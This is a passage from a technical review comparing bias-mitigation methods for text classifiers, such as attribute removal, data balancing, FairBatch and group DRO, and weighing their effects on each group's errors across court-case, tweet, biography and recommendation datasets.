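| China, region | 56.4 | 55.9 | 50.8 |

Adversarial removal did worse than ordinary training on nine of the ten attributes. It did better only on defendant states, by 3 points. It never beat balanced sampling, so that gain probably came from the sampling.

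The US results look like failed training. When the adversary was trained to predict whether a decision was liberal or conservative, average F1 over the two groups fell from 78.1 to 41.0. The encoder may have lost much of its ability to do the target task, as happened when Elazar and Goldberg set $\lambda$ too high. The attribute is also a poor candidate for removal because what counts as a liberal decision depends partly on the subject of the case, which the classifier had to predict. Yet the difference between the two groups was smaller than with any other method that Chalkidis and colleagues applied to the same language model, so a comparison of gaps alone would rank this classifier first.

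Without the US cases, adversarial removal still scored about four points lower than balanced sampling on average across the other eight attributes. Only three of the ten attributes are demographic. Removal scored 3.0 points lower on the applicant's gender, 8.1 on the applicant's age and 7.0 on the defendant's gender.

There was little reason to expect removing some of the other attributes to help. Hiding the area of law from the classifier, for example, doesn't make public-law cases easier to predict. With ordinary training, the classifier scored 83.4 on Swiss criminal cases and 56.9 on public law. Chalkidis and colleagues suggest that Swiss criminal case law is more uniform and therefore easier to predict.

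The smallest group had the lowest score for only four of the ten attributes. In the European cases, men made up about three quarters of the applicants whose gender was known, but the classifier scored lower on their cases (54.4) than on women's (60.6). A worst-group score also doesn't show which group scored lowest, and that group may change after the protected attribute is removed.

Chalkidis and colleagues note that methods of this kind have raised worst-group performance in controlled experiments. By contrast, the groups and classes in their own tests were unbalanced, and both changed over time. The experiment with skewed tweets was controlled, since researchers had created the shortcut that removal took away. In the court cases, nobody had established that a shortcut was lowering performance for the worst-served groups.

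### Combined attributes

Debiasing that helps women or Black authors on average may still leave Black women worse off. In *Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases*, Subramanian, Han and colleagues (2021) tested INLP on hate speech detection, using tweets labelled with the author's gender, race, age and location. Each attribute had two values, so one or more attributes can define $3^4 - 1 = 80$ overlapping groups, such as women, older women or older women in the US.

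Performance dropped drastically after four rounds of ordinary INLP, which can delete one direction per group in each round. Subramanian and colleagues instead deleted, in each round, only the main direction that the classifiers shared.

They measured how far each group's TPR was from the overall TPR, and reported the average and the largest of these distances. For each version of INLP, they chose the fairest model on development data that gave up no more than 5% or 10% of its performance. These are the results on test data:

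| Classifiers trained to detect | Allowed loss | F1 | Average distance | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 0.806 | 0.102 | 0.338 |
| Each attribute separately | 5% | 0.763 | 0.079 | 0.333 |
| Full combinations of attributes | 5% | 0.785 | 0.083 | 0.312 |
| All 80 groups | 5% | 0.778 | 0.086 | 0.453 |
| All 80 groups | 10% | 0.737 | 0.054 | 0.199 |

With a 5% allowance, the version that targeted all 80 groups reduced the groups' average distance from the overall rate but raised the largest distance from 34 points to 45. With a 10% allowance, the same version had both the smallest average distance and the smallest maximum distance in the table.

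The distances don't show which groups gained. A group 45 points from the overall rate could be above or below it, and the overall rate may itself have fallen. The test set had about 5,000 tweets, so some of the 80 groups must have contained very few hateful ones. The largest of the 80 distances is also especially sensitive to chance.

### Toxicity detection

A toxicity classifier can harm a group by flagging its harmless posts. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, used adversarial training to make a hate speech classifier rely less on signs of African American English (AAE). They report that the classifier wrongly flagged AAE text much less often, with little loss in overall performance.

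The lower false positive rate for AAE is an improvement for the disadvantaged group, and it fits the theory, since the classifier had learned a shortcut from its labels. Annotators tend to perceive AAE as toxic, so a classifier trained on their judgements learns to associate the two. But the lower rate doesn't by itself show that the classifier became more accurate on AAE. If it also missed more abusive AAE posts, the targets of those posts would be less protected. And if the test labels came from the same annotators, some correct decisions about AAE would be counted as errors.

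Shrestha and Srinivasan require a method to reduce bias without harming any group, and they show that this is possible, but their method doesn't remove the protected attribute. They collect harmless posts in the validation data that the classifier wrongly flags, replace words in each post until a second classifier no longer flags it, and add the altered posts to the training data. They do this for every community.

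On one dataset, a version of this method reduced the false positive rate from 20.7% to about 18.5% for the worst-affected communities and from 9.5% to about 8.6% for the others. F1 scores barely changed. Most of the gap between the two groups remained, and the worst-affected communities still had more than twice the false positive rate of the others.

Across five models, three datasets and four versions of the method, 48 of 60 runs met the requirement, which was lenient. The difference in false positive rates had to shrink by only 4% of its original size, which is less than half a percentage point on this dataset, and F1 scores could fall by up to 5%. Shrestha and Srinivasan defined minority communities by their false positive rates, so which communities counted as a minority depended on the classifier. For their simplest model, tweets labelled Asian belonged to the minority in one dataset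 and to the majority in the other two.

### How far to trust these results

Poor tuning could explain some of the unfavourable results, most clearly those on US court cases. Zhu and colleagues' figures are for a single setting of INLP. Han and colleagues searched more widely over the weight of the adversary, which may partly explain their gains on tweets. But tuning can't create a benefit where no shortcut exists. A fairer comparison would choose every method's settings by worst-group accuracy on development data and give ordinary training the same number of attempts.

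Most of the results by group also come from older or smaller encoders. Li and colleagues used a recurrent network, and Chalkidis and colleagues used a small six-layer language model. Newer encoders may lose less useful information. After Simai and colleagues' nonlinear removal, profession accuracy was about 70% with GPT-2 and 81% with LLaMA. However, the removal was not equally complete, since an attacker recovered gender somewhat more often from LLaMA (63%) than from GPT-2 (58%). The accuracy figures also combine men and women, so they don't show whether accuracy improved for the gender that was worse off in each profession.

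Errors in the group labels usually make groups look more alike than they are. If a share $e$ of each of two equally large groups carries the wrong label, and these errors are unrelated to the classifier's mistakes, then

$$\text{measured gap} = (1 - 2e) \times \text{true gap}$$

With 10% of the group labels wrong, a true accuracy gap of 20 points appears as 16. If removal raises one group's accuracy by 5 points and lowers the other's by 5, the changes appear as a 4-point rise and a 4-point fall. Such errors shrink opposite changes but don't reverse them, so they can't explain why both genders lost accuracy in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. Dialect labels are a harder case, because the words that determine the label can also affect whether the classifier is right.

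The biographies and court cases also have only two gender labels, so these studies can't show whether removal helped or harmed people who are neither men nor women.

Chance is the most serious problem in measuring accuracy for small groups. Mogharabin and colleagues also predicted deaths in intensive care from hospital records, and measured accuracy for the combination of gender, race and age where it was lowest. In the main results, INLP, R-LACE and LEACE each lowered this accuracy from 65.8% to 58.3%. In the averages over three runs, the same methods raised it from 50.0% to between 56% and 58%, with standard deviations of 8 to 11 points. A single run could therefore have shown either a gain or a loss for the worst-served group.

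## Comparing removal with methods that target group errors directly

Removing an attribute affects a group's errors only indirectly. Other methods balance the training data or adjust training according to each group's errors, and most are not designed to hide the attribute. Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, tested both approaches on the same data.

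### Leakage and gaps in one experiment

They trained classifiers on 100,000 tweets with a skew of 0.8 and tested them on 8,000 tweets in which all four combinations of dialect and sentiment were equally common. DeepMoji stayed frozen, with two trainable layers and a final linear layer on top. They compared ordinary training with seven methods:

- INLP, class by class.
- Three diverse adversaries.
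- Two contrastive methods, which pull together the encodings of texts with the same target label and mix the groups. One mixes them across all texts, the other within each class.
- FairBatch, which draws more training examples from whichever group has the higher loss.
- Loss balancing, which penalises differences between the loss for each combination of class and group and the overall loss.
- A gated model, which receives the protected attribute as an input.

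They repeated the experiment on biographies, using frozen BERT encodings. The fairness score below is 100 minus the RMS gap in points, and leakage is the accuracy of a nonlinear attacker. All figures are averages over five runs.

| | Tweets: accuracy | Tweets: fairness | Tweets: leakage | Biographies: accuracy | Biographies: fairness | Biographies: leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.3% | 61.2 | 87.9% | 82.3% | 85.1 | 98.0% |
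| INLP | 73.3% | 85.6 | 86.7% | 82.3% | 88.6 | 97.6% |
| Diverse adversaries | 75.6% | 90.4 | 78.8% | 81.9% | 90.6 | 88.6% |
| Contrastive, all texts | 75.8% | 88.1 | 54.2% | 82.1% | 84.3 | 76.3% |
| Contrastive, within classes | 74.1% | 84.1 | 80.1% | 81.8% | 85.2 | 84.9% |
| FairBatch | 75.1% | 90.6 | 88.4% | 82.2% | 89.5 | 98.0% |
| Loss balancing | 75.2% | 90.1 | 85.7% | 81.7% | 88.4 | 97.2% |
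| Gated model | 76.2% | 90.1 | 100.0% | 83.7% | 90.4 | 100.0% |

On the tweets, every method made the classifier fairer and more accurate. INLP narrowed the gap by 24 points but reduced leakage by only about one point. This is probably because the linear final layer could no longer use dialect, while the nonlinear attacker still could. The gated model leaks dialect completely by design, but its gap was about as small as the adversarially trained model's.

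In estimates from the balanced test, accuracy on the two combinations that were rare in training (sad AAE and happy SAE tweets) rose from about 53% to 66% with INLP, and to 70% or 71% with the adversaries, FairBatch, loss balancing and the gated model. Accuracy on the common combinations fell from about 92% to 80% or 81% with all five. On this dataset, targeting errors directly worked about as well as good adversarial training.

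The contrastive method that mixed all texts reduced leakage the most on the biographies but left the gap slightly wider than ordinary training did. Shen and colleagues suspect that contrastive training struggles with 28 classes. Only the gated model raised accuracy on this dataset. The study doesn't give separate rates for women and men, so we can't tell whether the gender with the lower rate in each profession gained.

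### How much the correlations show

Shen and colleagues also computed the correlation between low leakage and small gaps. It was 0.072 on tweets and −0.222 on biographies, and they concluded that leakage and gap size are not meaningfully related.

They sorted the classifiers into five families: ordinary training, removal (INLP and adversaries), direct methods (FairBatch and loss balancing), the gated model, and the contrastive methods. They fitted a two-dimensional normal distribution to the five runs of each method, then drew 20,000 random points from each family to give the families equal weight.

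The 100,000 points contain no more evidence than the runs they come from. If the eight kinds of classifier were eight independent observations, the 95% confidence interval around 0.072 would run from about −0.67 to 0.74. The result also depends on which methods are included. An approximate recalculation from the published averages and standard deviations gives 0.06 for the tweets. Leaving out the gated model raises this to about 0.3, and leaving out ordinary training instead lowers it to about −0.25.

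The individual cases are better evidence than the correlations. The gated model had a small gap without hiding the attribute, while the contrastive method didn't have a small gap on the biographies despite a large reduction in leakage, from 98% to 76%. Both cases are consistent with the proof that full class-conditional independence closes the TPR gap, because no method came close to full removal on the biographies. Shen and colleagues chose each method's settings by accuracy and gap, so the experiment doesn't show how the gap changes as a single method removes more of the attribute.

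### Balancing the training data

The simplest direct method makes group and target label unrelated in the training data. If $n_y$ is the number of texts in class $y$, $n_{y,g}$ the number of those from group $g$, and $|G|$ the number of groups, each text gets the weight

$$w_{y,g} = \frac{n_y}{|G|\, n_{y,g}}$$

In the skewed tweets, 40,000 of the 50,000 happy tweets are AAE. Each of these gets a weight of 0.625 and each happy SAE tweet a weight of 2.5, so both dialects count as 25,000 happy tweets. Dialect then no longer helps predict sentiment, so the classifier is less likely to use it as a shortcut. Downsampling achieves the same balance by discarding 30,000 of the happy AAE tweets.

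*Balancing out Bias* compared several versions on the biographies:

| | Training texts | Accuracy | RMS gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 257,000 | 82.3% | 16.0 |
| Reweighting, genders equal overall | 257,000 | 82.3% | 15.6 |
| Reweighting, genders equal within each profession | 257,000 | 75.7% | 13.9 |
| Downsampling, genders equal within each profession | 37,000 | 79.4% | 9.7 |
| Reweighting, all 56 combinations equal | 257,000 | 74.7% | 7.4 |
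| Downsampling, all 56 combinations equal | 5,000 | 66.1% | 10.9 |

Balancing the genders across the whole dataset had almost no effect, because the dataset is already close to balanced and the bias comes from the gender mix within each profession. Making all 56 combinations of gender and profession equally common reduced accuracy the most, because a rapper's biography then counts for far more in training than a professor's.

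The best compromise used only a seventh of the data. It kept the professions in their original proportions, so its size depended on the profession with the most uneven gender split, which was dietitians (183 men out of 2,567). Balancing the genders within each profession without keeping those proportions would leave about 192,000 texts, which might reduce accuracy less.

On the tweets, downsampling raised accuracy from 71.6% to 74.0% and cut the gap from 31.0 points to 21.5, about the same as a single adversary. Diverse adversaries cut the gap further, to 18.5 points, but took 109 times as long as ordinary training. A single adversary took 36 times as long, and downsampling took 0.8 times as long.

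Like removal, balancing targets the shortcut and does little for a group whose texts are hard to classify for other reasons.

### Using the attribute as an input

The gated model in *Balancing out Bias* uses the author's dialect explicitly, because knowing the dialect can help a classifier interpret words. The model has one encoder shared by all texts and an extra encoder for each group. The final classifier receives the outputs of the shared encoder and the encoder for the author's group.

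Trained on the skewed tweets without balancing, this model used dialect as a shortcut and did much worse than an ordinary one, with a gap of 65.2 points. With balanced training, the gap was 13.8 points and accuracy was 74.9%, both better than with diverse adversaries. An ordinary network enlarged to about the same number of weights did not improve in the same way, so the model's size alone does not explain the gain.

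When the author's group is unknown, the model can run the text through all the group encoders and average their outputs, which approximates an equal blend of the group-specific rules. When the group is known, the weights can be tuned instead. For the tweets, tuning reduced the gap to 7.1 points without balanced training, with an accuracy of 73.5%. The tuned weight on the other group's encoder was 0.64 for one dialect and 0.99 for the other, so an organisation using this method would have to accept treating authors of one dialect almost entirely as if they wrote in the other.

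### Adjusting the sample during training

Balanced training sets the mix of examples once. FairBatch, which Roh, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *FairBatch*, introduced, changes the mix as training goes on. To aim for equal opportunity with two groups, it draws a member of group 0 in the favourable class with probability $\lambda$, and a member of group 1 in that class with whatever probability remains for the class. After each pass through the data, it compares the two groups' losses in the class, $L_0$ and $L_1$, and updates

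$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \mu \cdot \text{sign}(L_0 - L_1)$$

where $\mu$ is a small step. In the skewed tweets, happy AAE tweets start at 0.4 and happy SAE tweets at 0.1. If the SAE tweets have the higher loss and $\mu$ is 0.01, the next pass uses 0.39 and 0.11.

Roh and colleagues prove that $\lambda$ lands within one step of the best value when there is only one gap to close and the losses meet a convexity condition. There is no such guarantee for neural networks. The method also aims only to make the losses equal, so it can close the gap by making the better-served group worse off. Each update reduces that group's share of the sample, and nothing in the objective rewards keeping its accuracy high.

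### Training for the worst-off group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead minimises the highest loss of any group:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y) \mid g\big]$$

Harming a better-off group doesn't reduce the worst-group loss unless it helps the worst-off group. The groups are usually combinations of attribute and target class, such as sad tweets in African-American English.

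*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* found that minimising the worst group's loss often makes little difference to large networks by itself. These networks can fit every training example, so every group's training loss falls close to zero. There is then no worst group to prioritise during training, and gaps between groups appear only on new data.

The paper's text experiment used BERT to judge whether one sentence contradicts, follows from or is neutral towards another. Groups were defined by the answer and whether a negation word was present. Worst-group accuracy was 65.7% with ordinary training and 66.4% with group DRO. When the researchers stopped training early, it was 66.0% with ordinary training and 77.7% with group DRO, while average accuracy was slightly lower with group DRO (81.4%) than with ordinary training (82.8%).

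A strong penalty on large weights worked well for images but not for BERT, so practitioners have to find the right form of regularisation by experiment. The groups in the training data must also resemble those in the data the classifier will be used on. Methods that targeted the worst-performing group tended to fail on the FairLex court cases, where the mix of groups and outcomes changed over time.

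### Training that leaves no group worse off

None of these objectives prevents a group from doing worse than it would with ordinary training. Several recent methods add that requirement. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) states it as a condition on the expected loss $R_g$ of each group:

$$R_g(h) \le R_g(h_0) \quad \text{for every group } g$$

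where $h_0$ is the ordinary classifier and $h$ the new one. This is stricter than Zhu and colleagues' basic test, which protects only the group that did worse at the start.

*Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (2025) uses a shared encoder and a separate classifier for each group, subject to this condition. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) maximises the smallest relative improvement any group makes over a baseline, and proves that no group's expected loss then exceeds its loss under the baseline. The proof requires the baseline to be one of the classifiers the method can choose. It concerns expected loss, so a group can still do worse on new data if the training sample is small.

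Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025), in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, avoid using group labels altogether. They train one model to divide people into groups and a separate classifier $h_k$ for each group $k$, aiming for two conditions:

$$R_k(h_k) \le R_k(h_0) \qquad \text{and} \qquad R_k(h_k) \le R_k(h_j) \quad \text{for every other group } j$$

One method trains separate classifiers so that each group does at least as well with its own as it would with a single classifier for everyone or with another group's classifier. On five tabular datasets about income, reoffending, credit and bank marketing, this raised accuracy over a single classifier by 0.6 to 3.5 points. Dividing people by race, sex or age and training a classifier for each group lowered accuracy on all five, so separate classifiers can be harmful when each has less data to learn from.

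The main difficulty is that the two conditions apply to the groups the method has learned. If a learned group contains both men and women, its average loss can fall while the women's loss rises. Anyone using the method to protect women still needs gender labels on a test set to check how it affected them.

### Labels and the use of the attribute

All the direct methods need target labels for training. They differ in when they need group labels:

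| | Group labels in training | Group labels when in use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting or downsampling | Yes | No | Few examples of rare combinations |
| Gated model | Yes | Yes, unless it averages the encoders | Very biased without balanced training |
| FairBatch | Yes | No | Can level down |
| Group DRO | Yes | No | Depends on regularisation |
| Selective demographic experts | Yes | Yes | Treats people differently by group |
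| Cai and colleagues' method | No | No | Learned groups may not match protected ones |

Cai and colleagues note that rules requiring parity of treatment prohibit using sensitive attributes to make decisions, and that privacy rules can make the attributes unavailable. Their example is hospitals that have to remove identifying information from patient records before pooling them. Whether a rule about decisions also restricts the use of group labels in training is a separate legal question, and the answer may differ between countries and uses.

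Using the protected attribute as an input may be undesirable even where the law allows it. A hiring system with a gated model has to ask applicants for their gender or infer it, and some won't answer or will be mislabeled. Reweighting, FairBatch and group DRO avoid this problem because the trained classifier needs only the text.

### How the data change the ranking

The best method on one dataset may do badly on another. Han, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, varied the training data while keeping the test data fixed, and compared eight debiasing methods. They mixed the original distribution of classes and groups, $P$, with a balanced one, $Q$:

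$$P' = (1 - \alpha)P + \alpha Q$$

With $\alpha = 0$, about 90% of the nurses in the training data are women. The share is 50% with $\alpha = 1$ and 10% with $\alpha = 2$.

When the sentiments were equally common in the tweets, all the methods except INLP gave similar results at every level of skew. When 90% of the tweets were happy, reweighting and loss balancing were the most accurate. Adversarial training did less well, perhaps because an adversary trained on very unbalanced groups learns a biased representation of the attribute.

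On biographies, the adversarial methods were the fairest when only the gender mix within professions varied. They ignore the target class, so a large number of classes doesn't affect them. Downsampling lost accuracy because it discarded so much data. Loss balancing did best when gender and profession were both unbalanced, while FairBatch crashed in the most extreme settings because some batches contained no examples of a rare combination of gender and profession.

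INLP did best on a third task, predicting how positive a Facebook post was on a scale from 1 to 9. It raised the correlation between predictions and ratings from 0.63 to 0.70 and reduced the difference between male and female authors from 14.8 points to 11.5. Han and colleagues think a simple linear method suits a small dataset, because the more complex methods seemed to overfit. Balancing did not help on this task, and downsampling left so little data that the correlation fell to zero.

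Tuning can matter as much as the data. Subramanian, Rahimi and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness-aware Class Imbalanced Learning*, also tested classifiers on balanced tweets. As the training skew rose from 0.5 to 0.8, INLP's F1 score fell from 0.75 to 0.62, while its fairness score fell only from 88 to 84. With adversarial training, F1 fell from 0.76 to 0.74 and fairness from 83 to 76. At a skew of 0.8, a method that penalised differences between the groups' average outputs scored 0.73 on F1 and 93 on fairness.

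At that same skew, Shen and colleagues measured a gap of 14 points after INLP, and Subramanian and colleagues measured 16. *Balancing out Bias* reported 34, wider than the gap without debiasing. A comparison that tests each method at only one setting is therefore weak evidence of which is better.

### Associations and recommendations

Two studies outside attribute removal in text classifiers also found that bias inside a model can poorly predict how the model treats people. In *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) examined association bias, such as a tendency to link "he" with certain jobs. Association bias differs from leakage because it concerns how a model represents words about a group, not whether the model reveals who wrote a text.

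One thought experiment has four groups of people, from the north, east, west and south. Southerners use the word "northern" in negative remarks, and northerners never use it. Removing the word's negative association doesn't make a sentiment classifier more accurate on texts by northerners, and makes it worse at recognising negative texts by southerners. Debiasing words about a group helps that group's members only if they use those words more often than others do, or differently.

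Cabello and colleagues then compared 13 language models on three measures of association bias and on how well each model's guesses at missing words matched those of men and women. RoBERTa-base had one of the strongest gender associations by one measure, but its guesses matched men's and women's almost equally well. The three bias measures often gave conflicting results. The study reports only the signs of the correlations, and with 13 models even a correlation of 0.5 would not be statistically significant. The results are therefore stronger evidence against a dependable link between association bias and unequal performance for men and women than against a moderate one.

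In *Exploring How Fair Model Representations Relate to Fair Recommendations*, Vassøy, Kille and Langseth (2026) studied film recommendation systems. They measured how well a classifier could identify a user's gender or age group from the system's encoding of the user, and from the 40 films the system recommended. Removing this information from the encoding also made it harder to identify from the recommendations. When the AUROC for the encoding had fallen to about 0.6, the AUROC for the recommendations was already close to 0.5, which is chance level, so removing more would have brought little further benefit and could have made the recommendations worse.

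Leakage from the encoding was also a poor way to compare removal methods. Two methods with the same leakage could differ in how much their recommendations revealed about the protected attribute, and the method that was more efficient on real film ratings was less efficient on synthetic data with smaller differences between groups. Vassøy and colleagues treat leakage from the encoding as an upper limit on leakage from the recommendations, but this limit applies only to what the system computes from the encoding. Systems that leave out films a user has already seen can reveal something through the omissions, and in synthetic data with very different groups, even random recommendations revealed a little.

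The study measured whether groups received similar recommendations, but not whether those recommendations were equally good. If men and women want different films, making their recommendations more alike could make them worse for either group.

### Where removal still has an advantage

An organisation that controls its own classifier and wants fewer errors for a particular group has little reason to start with removal. Reweighting is quicker to try, and group DRO targets those errors more directly. The case for removal is stronger when the organisation supplies the encodings to others.

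One reason to use removal is privacy, which direct methods don't address. FairBatch and loss balancing left dialect recoverable from 86–88% of the tweets and gender from at least 97% of the biographies, about as often as after ordinary training. A clinic that shares encodings of patients' notes may want to prevent recipients from inferring ethnicity, even if no decision depends on it.

The other reason to use removal is that the direct methods need a known target task. A company that sells encodings of biographies can't balance the errors of classifiers its customers haven't built yet. Under Madras and colleagues' bound, thorough removal can still limit the demographic parity gap of all those classifiers.

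Both uses require much more thorough removal than narrowing the gap does. Even the contrastive method that brought leakage on tweets close to chance left gender recoverable from 76% of the biographies. Removal also does not protect privacy from recipients who have the original text, since they can compute their own encodings.

The two approaches can be combined. *Balancing out Bias* reports that adding balanced training to INLP or diverse adversaries reduced bias further. Someone who needs both private encodings and a fair classifier can balance the training data first, then apply an eraser and check each group's accuracy again.
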